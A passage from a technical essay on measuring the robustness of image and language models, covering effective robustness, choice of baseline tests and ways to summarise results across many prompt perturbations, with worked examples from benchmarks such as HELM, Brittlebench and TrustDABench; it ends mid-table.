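The idea of separating robustness from general ability comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models in 213 conditions. In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under a distribution shift, and model B's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. Model B is still more accurate after the shift, but they would call model A more robust because it loses 5 percentage points instead of 14.

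Their method has five steps:

1. Choose ordinary models for comparison. They used 78 models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, without any technique meant to improve robustness.
2. Convert each model's baseline and shifted accuracy to log-odds, using logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).
3. Fit a straight line through the results: logit(shifted) = w × logit(baseline) + b.
4. For the model under test, find the point on the line at its baseline score and convert it back to an accuracy. This is the expected score, β(baseline).
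5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one: effective robustness = shifted score − β(baseline).

The log-odds scale enlarges differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits.

The two drops in the example aren't enough to tell which model has the higher effective robustness, because that also depends on the line for ordinary models. If ordinary models with baselines of 80 and 90 score 68 and 80 on the shifted data, A is 7 points better than expected and B is 4 points worse. But if they score 75.5 and 76, A is half a point worse than expected and B is exactly as good as expected. A has the higher effective robustness if the expected score rises by more than one point between the two baselines.

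EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was trained on 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary model with that score would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

On four test sets collected separately from ImageNet, the line explained between 83% and nearly 100% of the variance in shifted scores. Most techniques for improving robustness left models close to the line. Training on more data helped in some cases, by up to 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, but another model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Robustness on artificial tests also poorly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to distortions such as blur and noise, and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial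 attacks.

Taori and colleagues also define "relative robustness", which has nothing to do with the relative drop. It is the change in the shifted score when someone applies a technique to a model:

relative robustness = shifted score with the technique − shifted score without it

A technique can lower both of a model's scores and still move it above the line, so effective robustness alone doesn't show that the technique is useful. For example, models trained on adversarial images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small changes between video frames, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5. They did better than their low baselines would suggest, but worse than the ordinary models.

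### Where the line fails in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues looked for similar lines in language tasks. They fine-tuned models of different sizes while varying the number of training steps, training examples and adjustable parameters, then plotted shifted scores against baseline scores. They found three patterns and one exception.

In sentiment analysis, NER and most of toxicity detection, the points lie roughly on a rising straight line. The line is less steep than the diagonal where the two scores are equal, so the absolute drop grows as the baseline score rises.

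This pattern gives a rough estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's effective robustness in NER. If the line for fine-tuned models runs from zero on both test sets to the fine-tuned model's scores in the BOSS table, a fine-tuned model with gpt-3.5-turbo's baseline of 36.53 would be expected to score 31.6 on CoNLL, 22.0 on E-NER and 20.8 on WNUT. Gpt-3.5-turbo beat these figures by 19.8, 8.3 and 12.6 points. It therefore has higher effective robustness than the fine-tuned model as well as smaller drops, although the fine-tuned model scores higher on all three sets.

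In question answering, as baseline scores improve, scores on the shifted sets rise slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the baseline data, and learn the task itself later.

Plotting ordinary scores instead of log-odds may explain part of the bend, because a line that is straight on the log-odds scale can look bent on an ordinary plot. For example, a line with a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale that passes through the fine-tuned model's scores of 93.14 on SQuAD and 51.19 on AdversarialQA predicts about 7 on AdversarialQA for a model that scores 50 on SQuAD, 24 for one that scores 80 and 41 for one that scores 90.

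The third pattern appears mainly in NLI, and no change of scale can straighten it. As accuracy on MNLI improves, accuracy on ANLI first falls and then rises, forming a V. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to mediocre models learning a "distractor task", such as checking whether the two sentences share words, which better models learn to ignore. The V is shallow, though. The plotted ANLI scores all lie between about 28% and 38%, and guessing would score about 33%.

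When challenge-set scores plotted against baseline scores form a V, fitting a straight line makes the weakest and strongest models look robust and those in the middle look fragile. The right-hand side of the V can also be very steep. After full fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 1.2 points higher than the smaller fine-tuned model on MNLI, the baseline (90.64 against 89.40), but almost 10 points higher on ANLI, the challenge set (45.97 against 36.19).

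Taori and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that the model ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among better models, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. ANLI's writers also selected items that fooled particular models, so a bend or jump in its results may come from this selection.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) provides a more recent example of robustness getting worse before it gets better. When a user appealed to authority, accuracy fell to 0% for the Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models did better, as did some large ones, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 36%. However, the paper compares robustness with model size, which is only a rough substitute for the baseline score.

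### The negative trend on AdvCivil

In toxicity detection, higher scores on Civil Comments were associated with lower scores on AdvCivil, the set of comments altered by an attack. Yuan and colleagues think the models came to rely more on shortcuts, which the attack removed.

The mix of labels could produce the same trend. T0-3B, which probably labelled most comments toxic, did much better on AdvCivil than on Civil Comments. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, did the opposite, scoring 89.70 on Civil Comments and 20.17 on AdvCivil. On each test set, the two models' scores add up to about 100, as one would expect if LLaMA-7B labelled nearly everything harmless. If a model shifted gradually from labelling most comments toxic to labelling most harmless, its AdvCivil score would fall as its Civil Comments score rose, even if it learned nothing about toxicity.

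This may not explain all of the trend, since Yuan and colleagues fitted it to fine-tuned models. But it is a good reason not to calculate effective robustness here. The expected score falls as the baseline rises, so a model with a good baseline could have positive effective robustness despite a poor score on AdvCivil. Balancing the labels, or scoring each label separately, would show how much of the trend remains.

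### A test of more than 350 question-answering models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of the method on a language task. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the baseline and 15 other datasets as the shifts. They fitted the line to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

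Fine-tuned models with different architectures fell on much the same line. Model size made little difference to effective robustness among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, and neither of two training methods designed to improve robustness had a noticeable effect.

How a model learned the task mattered more. Models that received only an instruction, or an instruction with a few worked examples, were well above the line. The best model prompted with examples scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, but did about as well on the shifted datasets. Fine-tuning GPT models on more examples, from 16 to 1,024, raised their SQuAD scores but reduced their effective robustness.

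These are averages over 15 datasets, and some showed a different pattern. On new questions about Wikipedia, which is also SQuAD's source, all the models scored almost as well as on SQuAD. On DROP, which requires reasoning with numbers, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly only after their SQuAD scores passed about 70. On SearchQA, the line was flatter, and most of the models without fine-tuning lost their advantage. A report that gives only the average effective robustness would omit these differences.

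The comparison is also uneven because the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD. For a model that was not, the SQuAD score may understate its general ability, which would make its expected score on other datasets too low. GPT-3.5-turbo's low score on Few-NERD may understate its ability in the same way.

### Models with different training data

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of baseline test can reverse which models look more robust. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of images with captions. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the baseline test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the baseline test was made from YFCC.

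A made-up language example shows why. Suppose one model trains on Wikipedia and another on news, and both score 60 on tweets.

| Model | Wikipedia test | News test | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Trained on news | 80 | 90 | 60 |

A model looks more robust when the baseline is a test that doesn't suit it, because it then reaches 60 from a lower starting score. The news model therefore looks more robust if Wikipedia is the baseline, and the Wikipedia model looks more robust if news is.

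Shi and colleagues solve this by using both baseline tests at once. Instead of a line, they fit a plane:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the two baseline scores, and expit converts log-odds back to an accuracy. Effective robustness is still the actual shifted score minus the expected one.

The difference was largest for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and similar renditions, one baseline explained 21.6% of the variance in shifted scores, while two explained 98.2%. The average effective robustness of LAION models over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points with one baseline to zero with two.

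An extra variable always improves the fit on the models used to make it, but seldom by that much. The plane also worked for some models outside the fit. For downloaded LAION models, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. For models that had later been fine-tuned on ImageNet, it fell only from 3.6 to 3.3.

The LAION models may still have been better at recognising drawings. Using two baselines only shows whether a model does better on the shift than its scores on both kinds of ordinary data would predict.

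The method is hard to apply to large language models because it requires knowing what every model was trained on. Shi and colleagues tested it only on images and compared two training sets at a time. A tester without access to the training data could still repeat the analysis with two or three plausible baselines, such as Wikipedia questions and news questions, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

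### Does good performance make robustness tests unnecessary?

In a 2026 paper, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task. They tested nine open models on six datasets, from film reviews in IMDB to graduate-level science questions in GPQA. They took 100 examples from each and ran every example in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of random noise (including none) and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's answers.)

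One study counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 of its answers were the same. A model's performance on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. The study concludes that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, because robustness will improve as models master each task.

Some evidence suggests that models need general ability before they can be robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on adversarially altered prompts. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost no robustness. Among the others, robustness tended to increase with a measure of model capacity.

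But the 92.4% comes from pooling all 54 combinations of model and dataset, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in performance scores. Average performance ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. The result therefore mainly shows that models give more stable answers on easy datasets. A robustness ranking compares models on the same dataset, where the link between performance and stability can be much weaker.

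Their own results include a clear exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but their consistency scores were 78% and 56% respectively. The fitted line has a slope of 1.05, so it predicts a consistency gap of about one point, not the observed 22. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. On MMLU, the two models were 6 points apart in performance and 40 points apart in consistency.

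Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare the models with a random baseline, to check that high consistency isn't a by-product of high accuracy. If a model has a 94% chance of being right in each of 24 configurations, and the results are independent, it will be right in all 24 on about 23% of examples (0.94²⁴). Both gpt-oss models are far above that figure on BoolQ.

However, this baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every question is equally hard and that errors are independent. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, and gets each of the other 20 right in 70% of configurations. Its average accuracy is 94%, and it gives the same answer every time on about 80% of the questions. This consistency rate is 57 points above the random baseline, but a fifth of its answers still depend on the configuration. Beating the baseline mainly shows that a model's errors are concentrated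 on certain questions, as one would expect from almost any model.

ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, measures how much a model's score on each example varies. On its WikiTableQuestions dataset, stronger models are generally more robust, but Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are one point apart in performance and 14 points apart in robustness. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness score (0.63) and the lowest performance (0.04). Its score is very stable because it nearly always fails. Across the 14 models listed for FinQA, the correlation between performance and robustness is about −0.1, but it rises to about 0.6 when Llama 3.1 8B is excluded.

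Even on easy tasks, accurate models can give inconsistent answers. All nine models scored 95–97% on IMDB, but between 6% and 19% of reviews got at least two different answers. Some of these differences may come from the temperature settings rather than the wording.

So performance helps predict which tasks are likely to be stable, but not which of two similar models is more robust. Model size isn't a good guide either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no strong relationship between size and sensitivity to prompt changes among ten models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues is also limited to small prompt changes, so it has little bearing on new sources of text or adversarial attacks.

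### Equal baselines in AgentPerturb

Xu and colleagues found larger differences among current models in *AgentPerturb* (October 2026). On APEX-Agents, the benchmark of office jobs, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean tasks. On the altered tasks, Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4. Because their clean scores are equal, Hunyuan-3-High has the smaller drop by every measure.

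They also compared relative drops with a general index of model capability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the index, yet their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

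These results are uncertain because each clean score comes from one run on 25 tasks and could easily be off by 10 points. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max may therefore not be equally good at the clean tasks. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is less likely to be due to chance.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured consistency, meaning whether answers stayed the same after changes that should make no difference, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how much scores fell when information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, which is another reason not to treat good performance as evidence of robustness in general.

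### How the comparison models change the answer

The APEX-Agents scores are also an example of fitting the line to too few models. Fitted to all ten models, the line is logit(shifted) = 0.69 × logit(baseline) − 0.43. Hunyuan-3-High has a baseline score of 64.0, or log-odds of 0.58, so its expected shifted log-odds are −0.03, which is a score of 49.3. Its actual shifted score was 54.1, so its effective robustness is 4.8.

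The last column of the table shows the results after removing just DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the fit.

| Model | Baseline score | Shifted score | Effective robustness, ten-model fit | Effective robustness, nine-model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | +13.0 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | +11.5 | +3.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | +4.8 | +3.9 |
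| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | +4.1 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | −12.9 | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | −25.2 | −33.7 |

Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Opus 5 goes from scoring above its expected score to scoring below it, and Kimi-K3 replaces DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the most robust model. The line then explains 80% of the variance, up from 48%. Qwen3.8-Max stays about 17.7 points behind Hunyuan-3-High in both columns because the two models have the same baseline, so any line gives them the same expected score.

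Kimi-K3 had the lowest baseline of the ten models, although it was among the three most capable on the general index. If chance lowered its score on the clean tasks, its expected score is too low and it looks more robust than it is. Random error in the baselines also makes the fitted line too flat, which makes strong models look more robust than they are and weak models less robust.

There is no agreed minimum number of models for fitting the line. Taori and colleagues fitted each line to at most 78 models, and Shi and colleagues used 103 to 148 for each comparison. A few dozen may be enough if they lie close to the line and cover the whole range of baseline scores. It is risky to extend the line to a new model that scores higher than all the others, particularly on a challenge set where scores can suddenly jump.

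An easy way to get more data points is to train the same model on different fractions of the training set, as Shi and colleagues did with fractions from 5% to 50%. Taori and colleagues found that, on ImageNetV2, training on less data changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the weaker versions were suitable comparison models. However, many versions of one model provide little evidence about how other kinds of model behave.

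The type of comparison model matters as much as how many there are. Awadalla and colleagues fitted their line to fine-tuned models, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero by design. If they had fitted it to models given worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned models would have had negative effective robustness. A score of zero therefore means that a model is typical of the comparison group, not that it is robust. If every model in the group performs poorly on tweets, a new model can perform just as poorly and still score zero.

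Effective robustness is worth reporting when someone claims that a new method or model is more robust than its baseline score would suggest, and enough comparison models follow a clear trend. The report should list those models, show the plot for each shifted dataset, and give the shifted score next to the effective robustness. It should also include the date of the fit, since newer models can change the fitted line. If there are only a few models, or the trend is V-shaped or falling, it is safer to compare models with similar baseline scores and leave out effective robustness.

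## Combining many perturbations within one task

Effective robustness, like the simpler measures, describes one comparison at a time. A tester who applies typos, paraphrases and a dozen other perturbations to the same task gets a separate drop for each, but usually wants a single figure for the task.

There are three common ways to combine a model's results under many perturbations into a single score for the task: averaging the scores across perturbations, taking the score under the worst perturbation, or counting the items the model gets right under all of them.

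### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose a model answers four items correctly, and a tester then makes three altered versions of each item, one with typos, one paraphrased and one with added quotation marks. If each perturbation makes the model get one item wrong, and it is a different item each time, the model's average and worst scores across the perturbations are both 75%. But it answers only one of the four items correctly under all three. The table compares this pattern with two others that have the same average.

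| Pattern | Typos | Paraphrase | Quotation marks | Average | Worst perturbation | Items surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each perturbation breaks a different item | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| All three break the same item | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Typos break three items, the others none | 25 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 |

The share of surviving items can't be higher than the worst score, and the worst score can't be higher than the average. Readers can work out the average and the worst score from a table of scores, but the share of surviving items requires the answers to each item. It also requires altered copies of the same items, which BOSS doesn't have.

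The best summary depends on how people will use the model. The average estimates the score when each input has one of the tested perturbations, in the same proportions as in the test. In the third pattern, if 60% of real inputs had typos and 20% had each of the other two perturbations, the expected score would be 55% rather than the average of 75%.

The worst perturbation matters when a system changes all its inputs in the same way. For example, an app might put quotation marks around every message before passing it to the model. A developer who doesn't yet know which of the tested changes the app will make can use the worst score as a lower bound.

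Per-item survival is relevant when many people ask the same question in different words and all of them need the right answer, or when one person can keep rewording a request until the model fails.

### The worst version of each item

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the HELM benchmark suite, takes the model's worst result across the altered versions of each item, then averages these results over all items. With right-or-wrong scoring, this average is the share of items the model gets right in every altered version. The same method works for graded metrics, such as an F1 score for word overlap.

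In HELM's main experiments, however, the rule had little to choose from. To save computation, the researchers combined several changes into one altered version of each item. They put the text in lower case, contracted phrases such as "it is", tried to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and replaced each space with one to three spaces. (For two datasets, they also used items that people had rewritten so that the right answer changed.)

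Testing one version that combines four perturbations takes less compute than testing four separate versions, but it doesn't show which change caused a failure. A model can also fail on a combined version of an item that it would answer correctly under each change separately. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points, far more than single perturbations did. The order in which they applied the two changes also affected the result.

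In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) applied the per-item rule to a larger set of versions. They took everyday requests to a chatbot, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A GPT-4 model then estimated the probability that each answer was better than GPT-4's own. The table gives results for four of the seven models, using the worst, average or best of the eleven phrasings for each request.

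| Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |

Gemma has the highest average score, but Llama has the highest worst-case score. Mistral scores higher than ChatGPT on average but lower in the worst case.

Llama's win rate of 9.38% combines the worst phrasing of every request, so no ordinary user would get it. Some of the gap between the worst and best results is also noise. Almost no phrasing was the worst for all seven models, so a tester cannot find the bad phrasings once and reuse them for other models.

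Per-item survival also depends heavily on the number of versions. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each version right, and the failures are independent, 73% of items survive three versions, 31% survive eleven and 21% survive fifteen. If the same tenth of the items fails every time, 90% survive in all three cases. A survival rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of versions, and rates from studies that used different numbers aren't comparable.

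### Weights

An average depends on how many perturbations of each type are in the test. Dhole and colleagues provide a good example in their results for RoBERTa on a sentiment dataset, SST-2. They sorted most of their alterations by the level of language they affect:

| Type of alteration | Number tested | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (vocabulary) | 30 | −5.83 |
| Morphological (word forms) | 2 | −25.5 |
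| Character | 2 | −16.5 |
| Word order | 2 | −1.5 |
| Syntactic | 1 | −8 |
| Semantic | 1 | −35 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 8.0 points if all 38 alterations count equally, and by 15.4 points if each type of alteration counts equally. Both averages use the same model and test results, but the first mostly reflects vocabulary changes because they make up 30 of the 38 alterations.

Weighting types equally isn't necessarily better than weighting alterations equally. It gives the only semantic alteration one sixth of the total weight, so leaving that alteration out would lower the average from 15.4 to 11.5. With equal weights for alterations, leaving it out lowers the average only from 8.0 to 7.3. If the tester knows how often each alteration occurs in real use, those frequencies are the best weights.

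Alterations that rarely apply also pull the average towards zero. One of those tested on SST-2 changed only 1% of the sentences, so it had no measurable effect on accuracy. That result is weak evidence of how well the model handles the change. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring only the items that an alteration changed and comparing them with their original versions.

### Gains that cancel losses

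Some perturbations improve scores, and in a plain average these gains offset the losses. Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Changing words lowered its accuracy by 3.22 points, and adding extra characters around the prompt lowered it by 4.52. But adding text to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, raised accuracy by 11.83 points. The average of the three changes is a gain of 1.36 points.

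*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by averaging the absolute size of each change, as Ackerman and colleagues did with Cohen's h. This average is a reasonable measure of how stable a model's scores are, but a less suitable measure of harm, because a model that improves under every perturbation would look as fragile as one that worsens by the same amount.

A third option is to count only the losses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *TrustDABench*, which tests data analysis by having models answer questions about spreadsheets and similar files. They altered the files in twelve ways that keep the right answer the same, such as shuffling rows, converting units or adding misleading columns, and reported two measures for each of eight models.

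The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the questions that the model answered correctly before any change:

ASR = failed altered versions of those questions / all altered versions of those questions

The robustness accuracy drop (RAD) first calculates the share of failed versions for each of those questions, adds up these shares, and divides by the number of original questions, including those the model got wrong:

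RAD = sum of the shares of failed versions / number of original questions

Neither measure counts the gain when an altered file leads the model to correct an earlier mistake, so RAD isn't a net drop in accuracy, despite its name.

The two measures also weight questions differently. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. The first has one altered version, which the model fails, and the second has nine, all of which it passes. The ASR is 10%, because the model failed one of the ten altered versions. The RAD is 50%, because the first question counts as a full loss and the second as none. This difference can matter because AIDABench-QA, one of the two source datasets, has 672 altered versions of 152 questions, or about 4.4 per question.

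On AIDABench-QA, the measures rank two of the models in opposite orders:

| Model | ASR | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.93 | 8.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.01 | 9.23 |

Qwen fails about twice as often on questions it originally answered correctly, but GPT-5.5 loses slightly more accuracy overall, probably because Qwen had fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing RAD by ASR gives a rough estimate of the share of all questions that a model first answered correctly and that also had altered versions. That share is about 23% for Qwen and 54% for GPT-5.5. Like the absolute drop, RAD therefore makes models with low baselines look more robust than they are.

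RAD also depends on how many questions the researchers managed to alter. They found valid alterations for only 67% of the AIDABench-QA questions, and the rest count as having no loss. Dividing by the altered questions alone would make every RAD about 1.5 times as large.

Counting only losses creates another problem when a model's answers vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whether or not the file has been altered, its ASR will be about 20% even though the alterations do no harm. This is because the model will, by chance, fail to repeat about a fifth of its original right answers. Running the unaltered questions a second time would show how much of the ASR arises this way.

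### The size and the number of failures

Another approach is to count how many perturbations cause serious harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models on questions about images distorted in 133 ways. These are 42 distortions, such as blur or rotation, at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down. The paper reports both the worst drop and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of the 133 settings in which a model loses more than 10% of its baseline score.

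On MMBench, a test of general image understanding, Molmo2-8B has a worst drop of 33.9 points and a severe-failure rate of 4.5% (6 settings). InternVL3.5-4B has a smaller worst drop, 30.5 points, but a higher severe-failure rate, 9.8% (13 settings). Molmo2-8B is therefore the safer choice for a user who encounters all these distortions about equally often.

An average would hide both kinds of failure. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's score averaged over all settings was about half a point higher with distorted images than with clean ones, but its worst drop was 7.4 points.

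The severe-failure rate depends on the mix of settings. Changes to colour and tone make up 30 of the 133 settings, while JPEG compression and pixelation together make up only 6. If the researchers added another 30 harmless colour settings, Molmo's rate would fall from 4.5% to 3.7%, although the model would be no more robust. Its worst drop wouldn't change. Adding settings can increase the worst drop but never reduce it.

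The threshold is also relative to the baseline. Gemma-3-12B scores 85.3 on MMBench and 33.0 on MMMU-Pro, so a severe failure means losing more than 8.5 points on MMBench but only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro. Its severe-failure rate is higher on MMMU-Pro (27.1%, compared with 8.3% on MMBench), even though its worst drop there is smaller (9.9 points, compared with 32.1). A fixed threshold in points would make the two rates easier to compare, but it would also make severe failures rarer for models with low baselines.

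### The Brittlebench results

Romanou and colleagues report the most detailed recent results of this kind for language models, in the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*. Their main experiment covers eight models, six multiple-choice benchmarks and fifteen perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, long runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
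- Prompt padding: five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording.

Benchmark designers also choose how strong each perturbation is. *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, whereas HELM uses 10% for misspellings, so their results for "typos" aren't comparable.

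The main summary takes the largest drop in each of the four perturbation groups and averages them. The next table compares this average with the plain average over all fifteen perturbations and the drop from the single worst one, both calculated from the detailed results. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Baseline score | Average of the four group drops | Plain average of fifteen drops | Worst single drop |
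|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 2.58 | 1.48 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 3.57 | 1.97 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 4.23 | 2.59 | 7.49 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 4.60 | 2.34 | 9.27 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.97 | 5.13 | 4.07 | 9.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.08 | 10.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 6.63 | 2.44 | 16.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 11.45 | 4.73 | 21.61 |

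Claude Opus 4.5 is first and Llama 3.1 8B is last by all three measures, but the order in between changes. GPT-5 is fifth by the published average and seventh by the plain one. Qwen3 8B moves the other way, from seventh to fourth, because quotation marks lower its score by 16.47 points while most of the other changes lower it by less than 2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do with more reasoning.

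The word-level group has six perturbations and the other groups have three, which makes the word-level changes look worse. The largest of six drops will usually be bigger than the largest of three, even if the perturbations are equally harmful on average. If the researchers had included only three of the six word-level changes, chosen at random, Claude's drop for the group would have been about 5.4 points on average instead of 6.49. That is still much larger than its drop for any other group, so group size explains only part of the difference.

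The paper's description of the calculation is also slightly misleading. It defines the group drop as the worst drop on each benchmark, averaged over the six benchmarks. But the figures match averaging each perturbation's drop over the benchmarks first, then taking the worst average. For example, GPT-5's word-level drop of 9.32 equals its average drop for typos. Taking the worst drop on each benchmark before averaging could only give the same figure or a larger one.

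The published figures also leave out some gains. All three kinds of paraphrase improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 1.9 to 2.4 points, but its paraphrasing drop appears as −0.01. If the least helpful paraphrase counted as a drop of −1.92, the model's average would be 5.25, almost the same as GPT-5's, instead of 5.72.

Perturbations also affect how models rank. Among the six open-weight models (those whose parameters are public), a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Claude and GPT-5, and it counts a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a complete reshuffle.

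Rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, show the size of the changes better. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for new lines. Rankings would look fairly stable in a test that changed only the spaces around punctuation.

### Splitting the variance

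Romanou and colleagues also measure brittleness without using drops at all. They split the variance of the right-or-wrong marks (1 or 0) into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is the mark, D is the item and P is the perturbation. Let p be the share of an item's versions that the model gets right. The first part, item difficulty, is the variance of p across items. It is large when the model gets every version of some items right and every version of others wrong. The second part, prompt sensitivity, is the average of p × (1 − p) across items. It is large when the model gets some versions of an item right and others wrong.

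The brittleness ratio is prompt sensitivity divided by total variance. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers sum each quantity across the benchmarks before dividing.

In the first pattern of the four-item example, the model gets two of three versions right for three items, and all three versions right for the fourth. Item difficulty is 0.021, prompt sensitivity is 0.167 and the ratio is 89%. In the second pattern, where all three perturbations break the same item, the ratio is 0. The model consistently fails that item, so the formula treats it as difficult, even though the model answered the original version correctly. (Including the original as a fourth version raises the ratio to 31%.)

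In the experiments, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than about 25% in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt version only once, so they can't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers. A harsher set of perturbations would also increase these shares.

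Dividing by total variance creates a baseline problem, much as dividing by the baseline score does for the relative drop. When answers are marked right or wrong, total variance depends only on average accuracy. It is highest at 50% and close to zero near 0% or 100%. Very accurate models therefore have little total variance, so a few unstable items can produce a high ratio.

Suppose model A always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Model B always gets 40 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions.

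| Model | Average accuracy | Unstable items | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance | Brittleness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 51% |
| B | 50% | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% |

Model B has ten times as many unstable items, but the ratio makes model A look more than twice as brittle. Reporting prompt sensitivity next to the ratio would prevent this misunderstanding. Prompt sensitivity is easier to explain when doubled, because it then equals the chance that two randomly drawn versions of the same item get different marks. This chance is 1% for A and 10% for B.

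### A default way to report perturbations

For most purposes, the best default is to report the mean and worst drop side by side for each type of perturbation, along with the number of variants. The next table does this for three of the models in *Brittlebench*. Each cell gives the mean drop and then the worst drop, in percentage points. A negative drop is a gain.

| Type | Variants | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
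|---|---|---|---|---|
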